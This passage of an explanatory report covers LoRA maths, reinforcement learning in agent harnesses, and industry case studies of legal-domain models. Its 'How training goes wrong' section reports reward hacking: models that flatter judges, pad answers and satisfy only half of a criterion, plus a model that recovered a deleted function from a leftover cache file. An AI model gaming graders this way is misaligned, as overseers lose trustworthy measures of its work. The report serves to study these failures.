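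The number of examples needed depends on what they have to teach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites a 2023 result in which 1,000 carefully chosen examples matched more than 50,000 noisy ones at teaching a general model to answer in a helpful style. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) relates such results to the hypothesis that the model already has most of the abilities it needs and that training mainly selects how it responds. Teaching a standard the model does not already have is likely to take more examples. O'Neill and colleagues found that increasing the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000 lowered the loss on unseen examples by about 20% on a leasing task and 8% on a security task, with similar gains for models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

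Quality matters most when examples are few. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model's performance rose with the best-rated training examples, fell as worse ones were added, and recovered only once the dataset was large. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical filter, in which judge models score each answer, rules remove clichés, and further steps drop near-duplicates and anything that overlaps with the test. A firm with 960 ratings would do better to have a partner read them all, since some will reflect a client's special instructions or a mistake.

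Training on fresh examples also helps more than repeating old ones. O'Neill and colleagues found that with 5,000 examples, the loss on unseen examples reached its minimum by about two passes, or epochs, and then rose. Using 10,000 fresh examples instead of repeating the 5,000, for the same total amount of training, lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons.

### The mathematics of a low-rank adapter

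Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A matrix *W* with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns turns an input vector *x* into an output vector *Wx*. Full fine-tuning can change every entry, so it replaces *W* with $W + \Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ is as large as *W*. LoRA restricts the change to a product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

*A* has *r* rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, and *B* has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and *r* columns. Here *r* is the rank, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the change. *A* reduces the input to *r* numbers, and *B* turns those numbers into a correction to the output. Each unit of rank therefore adds one pattern the adapter can detect and one correction it can make.

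Training adjusts $r \times d_{\text{in}}$ entries in *A* and $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ in *B*, or $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ in all. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix *W* at rank 16, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in *W*.

*A* starts with small random entries and *B* with zeros, so $BA = 0$ and training begins from exactly the original model. They cannot both start at zero. If *G* is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W'$, the chain rule gives

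$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}GA^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}B^{\top}G.$$

Only *B* starts at zero, so the first training step changes *B*, and *A* starts to change at the second. If *A* also started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. Because *B* starts at zero, corrections start small and grow faster as *B* grows, which is one reason short LoRA runs need a higher learning rate.

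Dividing by *r* lets developers change the rank without searching for a new learning rate. The product *BA* is a sum of *r* pieces, one for each unit of rank, and at the first step each piece has the same expected change. Dividing the sum by *r* turns it into an average, whose expected size does not depend on the rank.

LoRA mainly saves memory. Training software stores a gradient and usually two running averages for every weight it trains, so full fine-tuning often needs about ten times as many chips as running the model. LoRA stores these only for the adapter. It also needs less arithmetic because it never computes the gradient of *W*. For an *N* by *N* matrix, full fine-tuning takes $3N^2$ multiplications per token and LoRA takes $2N^2 + 6Nr$, or 67% as many in the example above. In practice this may not shorten training. O'Neill and colleagues measured almost the same time per step for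 both methods.

Adapters also add little to the memory and computation needed to run a model. The server computes *Wx* once for a batch of requests, groups the requests by adapter, and adds each group's $\frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$. Baseten's *Practical LoRA Research* (2025) puts a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model at about 200 megabytes. The model itself takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual precision, the same as about 70 such adapters. A firm could therefore keep separate adapters for separate practice groups, or for clients whose data must not mix, and run them all on one copy of the model. If it needs only one adapter, it can add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to *W* permanently and avoid the extra computation.

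### How close LoRA comes to full fine-tuning

Developers long disagreed about how much quality LoRA loses in achieving these savings. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) is the best-known attempt to settle this. The lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 on two public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. It searched for the best learning rate in each condition, since a rate that suits one method can work badly for another. For supervised training, it compared losses instead of task scores.

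On small and medium datasets, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly identical learning curves. Low-rank adapters followed the same curve at first, but the lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind. They kept improving but gained less from each further step. The researchers' explanation is that an adapter can store only so much information, and learning slows once the data contain more than that. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* turns this into a rough rule that the adapter should have at least as many parameters as there are output tokens in the training data.

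By this rule, 960 clause ratings of 200 tokens each need only 192,000 parameters, fewer than the about 3 million in even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Five thousand memos of 3,000 tokens each would need 15 million parameters, or about rank 5.

Parity depended on several settings:

- **Learning rate.** The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Across 14 models, the fitted ratio was 9.8. For runs of under about 100 steps, the researchers tentatively suggest a ratio of 15.
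- **Layers.** Adapters only on the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, did clearly worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. Extra rank did not make up for this. Attention-only adapters at rank 256 did worse than feed-forward adapters at rank 128, with about the same number of parameters.
- **Batch size.** This is the number of examples the software processes before each update. On a 10,000-example dataset, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as batches grew, whatever the rank. Both methods did best with small batches, so the penalty is easy to avoid.

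In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, because each attempt at a task supplies so little information.

Thinking Machines Lab sells a fine-tuning service built on LoRA, so tests by others matter. Baseten, which also sells fine-tuning, trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes and had five model judges grade each note pass or fail. With 1,000 examples, all LoRA ranks scored about the same as full fine-tuning. With 30,000, ranks 1 and 4 scored lower than full fine-tuning, while ranks of 8 and above still matched it. This pattern fits the capacity argument, and the test measured the quality of the notes as well as the loss.

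The larger study by O'Neill and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in 72 matched settings, on nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and found a small but consistent gap. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss every time, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Capacity does not seem to explain the gap. On the leasing task, which had only about 1.1 million training tokens, rank 8 was still slightly worse than rank 64, even though rank 8 had many times more parameters than the rule requires. Raising the rank to 128 brought almost no further improvement.

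O'Neill and colleagues also found a different ratio of learning rates. LoRA did best at 0.001 for models of every size, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Part of the difference may arise because their runs lowered the rate gradually during training, while Thinking Machines Lab held it constant. When O'Neill and colleagues tested a constant schedule too, it did clearly worse than the decaying one at 0.001 but no worse at 0.0003, so a constant schedule probably favours a lower rate. They also tried only rates spaced about a factor of three apart, so they could not distinguish a ratio of 33 from one of 20.

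A badly chosen learning rate can reverse a comparison between full fine-tuning and LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two on sorting safe from unsafe prompts, using learning rates fixed in advance. Full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, a statistically significant difference over 15 repeats. But at lower rates, LoRA reached 86–87%, while full fine-tuning barely changed. At five times the preset rate, LoRA dropped to 68%. The preset rates differed by the recommended factor of ten, but both were four times too high for this task, and LoRA was more sensitive to the error.

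The same problem affects claims for improved versions of LoRA. Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues (2026), in *LoFT*, argue that standard LoRA often trails full fine-tuning and present a variant that narrows the gap. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, compared LoFT and eight other variants with standard LoRA, tuning the learning rate for each. The best results differed by only 1–2%, and no method was consistently best. Of 64 earlier studies they reviewed, 46 had used a single fixed learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found only one variant that clearly beat standard LoRA's best score on a set of language tests, by 1.7 points. A firm will usually gain more by trying a few learning rates than by trying the same number of variants.

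### What equal loss leaves open

Two models with the same loss give the desired tokens the same probability on average, but they may differ on the few tokens that matter. Suppose a 3,000-token memo contains nine severity ratings, and training lowers the probability of the right word from 0.9 to 0.3 in each. The total loss rises by 9 × ln 3, or 9.9 nats, but the average per token rises by only 0.003. O'Neill and colleagues measured a gap of about this size between LoRA and full fine-tuning at 32 billion parameters. Such a gap could come from harmless variations in wording or from nine wrong ratings, and a rubric that requires every criterion to be met would fail the memo with the wrong ratings.

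O'Neill and colleagues tested how well loss predicts quality by having a model grade the output of 220 training runs. For a given model, dataset and method, a lower loss generally went with better output, so loss is a reasonable way to choose a learning rate. It was a poor way to compare Llama with Qwen models, because Llama models could have a lower loss and still produce worse output. It was also a poor guide to how long to train, because after two epochs the loss on unseen examples rose while the graded quality held steady or improved. However, the model became worse at following other instructions, which neither the loss nor the grades would show.

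Even equal scores on the task can hide differences elsewhere. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, looked inside the trained matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top},$$

each of which detects one input direction $v_i$ and responds along one output direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. Full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to the existing parts. LoRA often added strong new ones whose directions resembled none of the originals. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these "intruder dimensions" and define them as directions whose cosine similarity to every original direction falls below a chosen threshold.

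Models with more intruder dimensions forgot more of their earlier training, even when they did equally well on the new task. To test whether intruder dimensions caused the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them after training. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, reducing the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength cut forgetting by a third and accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original dimensions of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the effect was specific to intruder dimensions.

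LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, though it caused more at high learning rates. It also did worse than full fine-tuning when researchers trained RoBERTa, a small, older model, on six tasks in a row and merged each adapter into the weights before training the next. Newer models may behave differently, but training each adapter from the original weights and keeping the adapters separate is a precaution that takes little effort.

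### Settings to try, and signs of trouble

Published advice on adapter rank varies widely. Baseten suggests 8 to 16, Thinking Machines Lab's service uses 32 by default, O'Neill and colleagues settle on 64, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the original experiments, recommends 256 for supervised training. Rank matters little on small datasets, so a firm can start in the middle of this range and focus on the examples and the learning rate.

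1. Test the untrained model with the best available instructions and a few of the partners' ratings in its context. If that fixes the problem, there is no need to train.
2. Write the training examples in exactly the form in which the harness will present the task, and count only output tokens towards the loss.
3. Put adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, with rank 32 and $\alpha$ = 32. Train for one epoch in batches of 8 to 16, with a learning rate that decays over the run.
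4. Try learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001, and choose the one with the lowest loss on unseen examples. If the best is at either end, extend the range.
5. Train on a quarter, half and all of the examples. If the results are still improving at the end, collect more examples before changing anything else.
6. Try a second epoch and then a higher rank. Keep either change only if it helps on unseen examples.
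7. Run the best one or two adapters in the full harness on held-out matters, alongside the untrained model.

Changing $\alpha$ has much the same effect as changing the learning rate, so the simplest approach is to fix one and tune the other. Shuttleworth and colleagues found less forgetting with $\alpha$ set to twice the rank than with $\alpha$ fixed at 8, so that setting is worth trying if the adapter damages the model's other abilities.

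| Sign | Likely mistake | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The loss hardly falls and the output looks like the untrained model's | A learning rate carried over from full fine-tuning | Multiply it by ten |
| The loss falls and then climbs during the first epoch, or the output never ends | A learning rate that is too high | Divide it by three |
| LoRA learns slowly at every rank | Adapters on the attention matrices only | Add the feed-forward layers |
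| A gap to full fine-tuning that grows with batch size | Batches that are too large | Use fewer than 32 examples per batch |
| More data helps a high-rank adapter but not a low-rank one | Too little capacity | Double the rank |
| Training loss falls while loss on unseen examples rises | Too many epochs | Stop at one or two and add fresh examples |
| The model continues the user's text instead of answering | Input tokens included in the loss | Exclude them |
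| Good results on unseen examples but not on new matters | Related clauses in both training and test sets | Split the data by matter |
| Low loss but failed memos | Examples that differ from what the harness sends, or errors in a few decisive words | Compare the formats, then grade the ratings separately |

For the Pinnacle problem, the harness could use the adapter only for ratings and the original model for the rest of the review. The adapter then cannot affect how the agent searches the data room or writes the memo. Training on examples of a clause and its rating would not improve that work anyway, because the examples do not show how to find the clause, when to reopen a file or how to check a total.

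## Reinforcement learning inside the harness

Through reinforcement learning on whole tasks in a harness, a model can learn when to reopen a file or how to check a total. Developers don't have to write out the right sequence of steps, but they do need enough tasks and a grader that the model cannot easily exploit.

### One group of rollouts

Most recent work on agents compares several attempts at the same task with one another. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced this method in 2024 as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It repeats five steps:

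1. Pick a task and have the current model attempt it several times in the harness. The attempts differ because the model samples its output at random.
2. Grade each finished rollout, which gives it a reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
4. Adjust the weights so that the model's outputs become more probable in rollouts with a positive advantage and less probable in those with a negative one.
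5. Start again with another task and the updated weights.

For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$, the advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j.$$

Suppose four memos on the same deal pass 31, 40, 40 and 45 of 50 criteria. Their rewards are 0.62, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.78, so their advantages are −0.16, +0.02, +0.02 and +0.12. The update makes the outputs that led to the last memo more probable and those that led to the first less probable, and barely changes the rest. Comparing rollouts within a group adjusts for the difficulty of the task. On a harder deal, 0.62 might be the best of the four scores and have a positive advantage.

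Training gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in a rollout and ignores text returned by tools. The rollout that produced the worst memo may include an excellent search, and training then makes that search slightly less likely. These errors even out over many rollouts because useful steps appear more often in the better ones, but this happens more slowly when rollouts are longer. Cursor, which makes the programming tool of the same name, notes in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that one bad tool call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward. Its engineers insert a hint at the faulty turn, such as a list of the available tools, and train the model to respond without the hint as it does with it.

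Many versions of the method also divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation. In the example this is 0.10, so the best memo's advantage becomes +1.19. But if the four memos had passed 40, 40, 40 and 41 criteria, the last one's advantage would be +1.73. A lead of one criterion, which could be a grading error, would then change the weights more than a lead of five. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives much the same reason for leaving the division out of Cursor's training. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* instead describes keeping the division and grading near-tied groups again.

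Rollouts are slow, so training software usually generates new ones while it is still updating the weights. Some therefore come from a slightly outdated version of the model. To correct for this, the algorithm computes the ratio $\rho$ of an output's probability under the current weights to its probability when the model produced it, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

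where "clip" keeps $\rho$ within the stated range. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an output with a positive advantage gets no further push once it has become 20% more probable, so one lucky rollout cannot change the model too much. GRPO uses a separate ratio for each token. Harvey trained its Tenet model with a variant called GSPO, which averages the ratio over the whole rollout.

### Why a small adapter can be enough

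A supervised example specifies every token of the output, whereas a rollout's reward is a single number. Thinking Machines Lab bases an argument about adapter size on this difference. The update from one rollout is the advantage multiplied by the direction in which the weights must move to make that rollout more probable. This direction depends only on the model and the rollout, so only the advantage can carry information about the reward. If the advantage can take *B* distinguishable values, it carries at most log₂ *B* bits, which is one bit for a right or wrong answer and less than six for a memo graded on 50 criteria.

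In one of the lab's mathematics experiments, 10,000 problems with 32 samples each supplied about 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters. Earlier research estimated that each parameter can store two bits, so the adapter could hold almost 20 times as much information as the experiment supplied.

If this explanation is right, rewards that carry more information should require larger adapters. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Gernitis, tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with three conditions: one reward per answer, per reasoning step or per token. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning in all three, and Gernitis concludes that the amount of information does not determine the rank required. But the runs may have been too short to show an effect. They used 1,600 rollouts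 of at most 1,536 tokens, which would supply at most about 2.5 million bits at one bit per token. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about a million parameters and could hold most of that.

Both results suggest that adapter rank rarely limits reinforcement learning. The information argument also explains why this kind of training is expensive, since half an hour of work on a memo yields fewer than six bits of information.

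A criterion that every rollout fails adds nothing to any reward and so does not affect the advantages. If the model never rates the Pinnacle clause correctly, reinforcement learning cannot teach it to, and the firm has to begin with the partners' examples. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing successes more frequent. Gernitis's results fit that view. With one reward per answer, accuracy rose from 37.5% to about 52%, close to the 53.5% of problems that the untrained model solved at least once in four tries. But when Cursor trained Composer 2, both the average score and the best of several attempts improved.

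### How Harvey trained Tenet

Harvey announced Tenet in August 2026. Harvey and Fireworks had trained a rank-64 adapter covering all of Kimi K3, including the attention and feed-forward weights. The training set had about 1,750 task environments built like LAB's. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey hired lawyers to invent disputes and case files and to grade how well models reasoned through them. It used no customer data.

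Each update used eight tasks with eight rollouts per task, and a rollout could exceed 1,000 turns. Training took two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips. Harvey used Kimi K2.6 to grade the work after comparing it with more expensive judges.

Harvey's reward combines the share of criteria passed with the number of underlying legal issues solved, and adds a bonus for a perfect score and a small term that favours concise documents. LAB counts only memos that meet every criterion, but rewarding only those would have wasted much of the training. If every rollout had a 10.8% chance of a full pass, 40% of groups of eight would contain no pass, so all their advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. The actual share of such groups would be even higher, because passes cluster on the easier tasks.

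| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Tenet | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB, held-out tasks | 10.8% | 19.7% | Different testers, and an extra tool for Tenet |
| LAB Contracts | 9.3% | 11.3% | Only 50 tasks, so a gain of one task |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% | Different harnesses |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% | Possibly different testers |

Fireworks puts the cost of a LAB task at $5.92 for Tenet and $5.62 for Kimi K3, so Tenet's better score did not come from much heavier use of the model. Neither APEX Agents nor Redline Bench was part of the training.

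### How much of Tenet's gain comes from training

The gain on LAB is hard to attribute. During training, Harvey added a "finish" tool to the harness and kept it for the test. Such a tool can prevent a run from ending too early, so it may account for some of the gain. Another problem is that Kimi K3's score came from Vals AI. Even without these problems, a gain of 8.9 points on 120 tasks is only 1.9 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples, which is just short of significance at the 5% level.

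An earlier project shows how much the apparent gain from training can depend on the source of the base score. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) reports that training raised GLM-5.1 from 85.3% to 91.3% of LAB's criteria. Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute* gives the trained model's all-pass rate as 12.6%. Fireworks scored the untrained GLM-5.1 at 89.2% of criteria, with an all-pass rate of 12%. Against those scores, training would appear to have added only 2.1 and 0.6 percentage points, respectively.

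On APEX Agents, the untrained Kimi K3 scored 67.5% in Harvey's harness, so the harness accounts for roughly 8.7 points of the 15.2-point gain and the training for the other 6.5. On Redline Bench, Harvey ran Tenet in the standard harness of Crosby, the benchmark's maker, and the gain was 6.2 points. This result is better evidence that the training made useful changes to the weights, because Tenet had never been run in that harness before.

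### The diligence result

In August, Harvey also reported results on LAB Diligence, where an agent must review a data room of up to 80 million tokens. The best existing system passed 43.8% of the criteria. GLM-5.2 passed 46.1% in a new harness, and 60.1% after training in it. The harness seems to account for about two points of the improvement and the training for fourteen.

The new harness used a recursive language model, a design that Prime Intellect traces to a blog post by Alex Zhang in October 2025. The harness loads the data room into a programming session. A "root" agent searches the documents with code and passes parts of them to sub-agents, each with its own context window. The sub-agents return their findings, so the root never has to hold all the documents in its context.

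Harvey's *Post-Training RLM Agents for End-to-End M&A Diligence*, a later update, shows that the 46.1% and 60.1% came from 20 data rooms, while the other results came from a separate set of 50. On those 50, the *untrained* GLM-5.2 passed 65.4% in the recursive harness. The apparent two-point harness gain therefore probably compares results from different data rooms. Across seven models tested on the same 50 rooms, the recursive harness raised the average from 23.3% to 62.4%. In the standard harness, no run read more than 1% of its data room.

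The fourteen-point gain is a fair estimate of what training added for GLM-5.2 within this harness, because both versions were tested on the same 20 data rooms. The training was supervised fine-tuning on the model's own most successful runs, not reinforcement learning. Before training, GLM-5.2 sometimes stopped too early or delegated too little. Afterwards, it matched the number of sub-agent calls much more closely to the size of the data room.

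Harvey used reinforcement learning to train a smaller root model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and its score on the 50 data rooms rose from 29.9% to 63.0%. The share of the data room that its agents read rose from 62% to 96%, although the reward did not include coverage. It is hard to say whether the harness or the training matters more, because the harness made thorough reading possible for every model, but this one needed training to do it reliably. Harvey does not report testing the trained root in the standard harness, which would show how much of the improvement depends on delegation.

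The results show that the root is the model to train. In a test on 30 rooms, changing the root model shifted the score by about 38 points on average, compared with 8 for changing the sub-agents. When Claude Opus 5 was the root, it processed only 3.8% of the input tokens.

### Composer 2 and the product's own tools

Cursor trained its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, also from Moonshot AI. The company first continued pre-training on code, then used reinforcement learning to update all the weights instead of an adapter. The rollouts ran in a copy of Cursor's production system with equivalent tools, but Cursor changed some of them for training. For example, it checked their inputs more strictly to teach the model to call them precisely.

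Because compaction was part of the harness, the model could also learn to do it well. The final reward applied to its summaries as well as its work, so summaries that lost important information became less likely. Cursor reports fewer errors than with a separate compaction prompt. A legal model trained this way might learn to keep the Pinnacle clause in its summaries.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, up from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repair, the score in Cursor's harness rose from 65.1% to 73.7%. But Moonshot AI reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 in its own set-up, so some of Composer 2's gain on that test may come from adapting to Cursor's harness. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 scored 61.7%, well above both figures for Kimi K2.5 (47.3% and 50.8%), so adapting to the harness is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. These comparisons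 combine the effects of both stages of training, so they don't isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning.

### Moving a harness's behaviour into the weights

A specialised harness adds instructions, checks and model calls to every task. If the model could learn to work the same way without them, a firm could go back to a simpler, cheaper harness. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes this as internalising the harness so that it can be removed at test time.

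The Stanford students who split LAB by matter tried this with Qwen3.5-9B. They used an automated search to build a legal harness that classified each task, tied findings to their sources, required structured notes before the final document and repaired errors. They then tested several ways of training the model to do as well in a plain harness as in the legal one. The table gives the share of criteria passed on 188 held-out tasks.

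| Training | Plain harness | Legal harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 69.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on runs from the legal harness | 39.9% | 62.7% |
| Matching a teacher on the teacher's own runs | 37.2% | – |
| Matching a teacher on the model's own runs | 45.9% | – |
| GRPO with a rubric reward | 67.5% | – |

GRPO closed 94% of the gap between the two harnesses, but it may not have trained the legal harness's methods into the weights. The model was trained in the plain harness and rewarded according to the rubrics, so it could have learned a different way to satisfy them. The same judge model supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so part of the gain may reflect the judge's errors. No version of Qwen fully passed any task. For GPT-5.5, the legal harness lowered the score from 85.5% to 75.6%, so a firm with a stronger model might see no benefit from the harness to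 train into the weights.

Supervised fine-tuning can work if the examples fit the harness the model will run in, although copying runs from the legal harness failed. In *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-9B worked in a minimal harness while a second agent reviewed each proposed action. The reviewer followed guidance from a specialised harness and, when necessary, replaced the action with one the minimal harness could execute. After training on these corrected runs, the model averaged 44.3% on three kinds of task without the specialised harness. Before training, it averaged 23.3% without that harness and 41.7% with it. In a separate comparison, training on runs from the specialised harness itself did much worse.

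### Why a trained model may do worse in another harness

The model is rewarded for its results, which depend partly on how well it handles the harness. A model trained in one harness therefore learns that harness's conventions along with the task. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists three kinds of dependence. The model may come to depend on one format for tool calls, so that another harness cannot read its output. It may rely on the order in which the harness presents the history. It may also rely on the harness to prompt it to reflect or stop, and plan badly without those prompts.

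Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on office-style tasks. They wrote three versions of each of five harness components, which gives 243 possible harnesses, and chose 18 in which every pair of versions appeared equally often. The scores below are for a 30-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Basic harness | 18 unseen harnesses | Claude Code |
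|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| In the basic harness only | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| Across 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

Training in one harness also improved performance in others, but much of the gain was lost. Training across 18 harnesses preserved nearly all of the gain in unseen combinations, with almost no loss in the basic harness. Its advantage over single-harness training was smaller in Claude Code, whose design was not among the 243. In two of the twelve comparisons there, models trained in a single harness scored about a point lower than they did without the training, which could be chance.

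*OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Training only in ZeroClaw added 13.5 points there but 4.6 in Codex. Adding Codex and OpenClaw to the training raised the gains to 20.3 points in Codex and 16.0 in ZeroClaw. A firm that expects to replace its harness should therefore vary the tool names, prompts and history format during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) recommends small harnesses with interchangeable parts for this, because the parts of production harnesses are hard to vary separately.

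### How training goes wrong

Reinforcement learning trains the model to satisfy the grader, whose verdicts are only a substitute for good work. Typical ways to exploit the grader include praising the answer within the answer, flattering the reader and writing at length. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three stronger models check the judge's verdicts. The stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge newly marked as met early in training, and 65% by the end. The trained model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward kept rising.

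With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, only implied the required statement, or addressed the right topic without making the right point. If a LAB criterion requires a memo to identify the Pinnacle clause *and* explain its effect on revenue, a model could learn to do only the first, and splitting the criterion in two prevents this.

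A stronger judge does not make up for an incomplete rubric. Models grading without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained with the stronger judge on 78.4% of prompts, a figure that *Checking the Checkers* (2026) quotes from the same research. Training had made the answers longer and more complete, but less accurate and less relevant. Developers should therefore have a second judge from another provider grade some of the answers throughout training, partly without the rubric, and stop training when that judge's scores no longer rise. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) runs this kind of check every 20 steps.

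Random grading errors are a different problem because they can hide real differences between memos. GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the stronger judges on about 8% of medical criteria. If errors occurred independently at that rate, the reward for a memo graded on 50 criteria would have a random error of about 0.04. That is tolerable in the first group of memos above, where the standard deviation was 0.10, but it would obscure the differences in the second group, where the rewards differed by at most 0.02.

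Numerical errors alone can also make training collapse. Large models such as Kimi K3 send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Tiny rounding differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them can send the same token to different experts, so the two programs calculate different probabilities for the same output. Harvey and Cursor record which experts each rollout used and reuse them in training. Cursor found that a fast approximation for division in one number format was enough to make training fail after about a hundred steps.

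A badly designed reward can do the same. When Gernitis rewarded each reasoning step, accuracy peaked at 46–51% and then fell to zero. The model had learned to write more and more steps until it reached the length limit without answering.

Useful training tasks can also run out. As a model improves, it passes some tasks on every attempt, and it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, many of them made by deleting a feature from working software and asking the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file. Yu and colleagues needed only 343 tasks for their reinforcement learning, but they had first fine-tuned the model on 892 successful runs by a stronger model. A firm with 40 suitable matters doesn't have enough for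 both training and testing, so it would have to invent more, as Harvey did.

### Work that no program can check

A program can check a mathematics answer against the known solution and run tests on software. For a legal memo, it can confirm that a quotation appears in the contract or that the contract values add up to the stated total. Deciding whether the loss of exclusive rights under the Pinnacle licence is a serious risk to the deal still requires an expert's rubric and a judge model.

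This works best for questions that experts can settle in advance. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which training with rubrics written without reference answers gave a HealthBench score of 32.0, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written with them. Training also does nothing to discourage false statements in a memo if no criterion mentions them, or to reward sound arguments that the rubric's author missed. Negotiation advice is harder still, because experienced lawyers may disagree about the right course, and the outcome depends on the other side.

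A firm can use programs to check quotations, sums and citations, and can deduct points for every statement the files don't support. Partners can then spend their time on the criteria that need judgement and on reading some of the memos that score highest during training, where signs that the model has learned to game the rubric are most likely to appear.

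## Retraining a whole open-weight model on domain text

Adapters and reinforcement learning on a few thousand tasks can change how a model works, but they are poor ways to teach it the contents of a large archive. An organisation with such an archive can continue pre-training a finished open-weight model on the archive's text, then repeat the later stages of training. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the news agency Reuters, did this to make a model called Thomson, which it began using in its products in August 2026. The model's technical report, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues), gives the data, cost and results.

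### When an adapter is too small

Under Thinking Machines Lab's rough rule, an adapter needs at least one parameter per output token, and in pre-training every token counts as output. Thomson Reuters trained on 200 billion tokens, so an adapter would have needed at least 200 billion parameters, about half as many as the 397-billion-parameter model the company started from.

The company tried gentler methods on the same text: low-rank adaptation, lower learning rates and shorter runs. Each did less damage to the model's general abilities, but the model also learned less about the domain. After the later stages of training, none of these versions beat a model that had not been trained on the domain text. Supervised fine-tuning was worse still, because it quickly eroded general abilities even when the training data included general examples. The team therefore updated every weight and dropped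 supervised fine-tuning as a separate stage. This does not settle whether adapters are worse, because Chen and colleagues leave for future work a comparison between updating all the weights and training an adapter on more text with the same amount of computing.

### Choosing a base and changing its values

An organisation needs its own tests before it can choose a base model. Thomson Reuters' experts had written more than 11,000 test items for 20 internal benchmarks, covering work such as drafting, tax questions and long research reports. The company has changed its base model many times, according to *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026). For the August version it used Qwen3.5-397B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team started from the finished model rather than a raw pre-trained one, to keep the abilities Alibaba had added in post-training.

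The first change concerned values. Thomson Reuters wanted a model that would discuss politically contested topics openly and without taking sides, and the base did poorly on its neutrality test. Together with Imperial College London, the company made an intermediate model called Snowdon. The researchers recorded the model's average internal activations on prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour, $\mu_S$, and on neutral prompts, $\mu_N$. The difference gives a direction *v*, which they used to edit the weight matrices:

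$$v = \frac{\mu_S - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_S - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad W' = W + b\,v^{\top}W, \qquad v^{\top}b = -\lambda.$$

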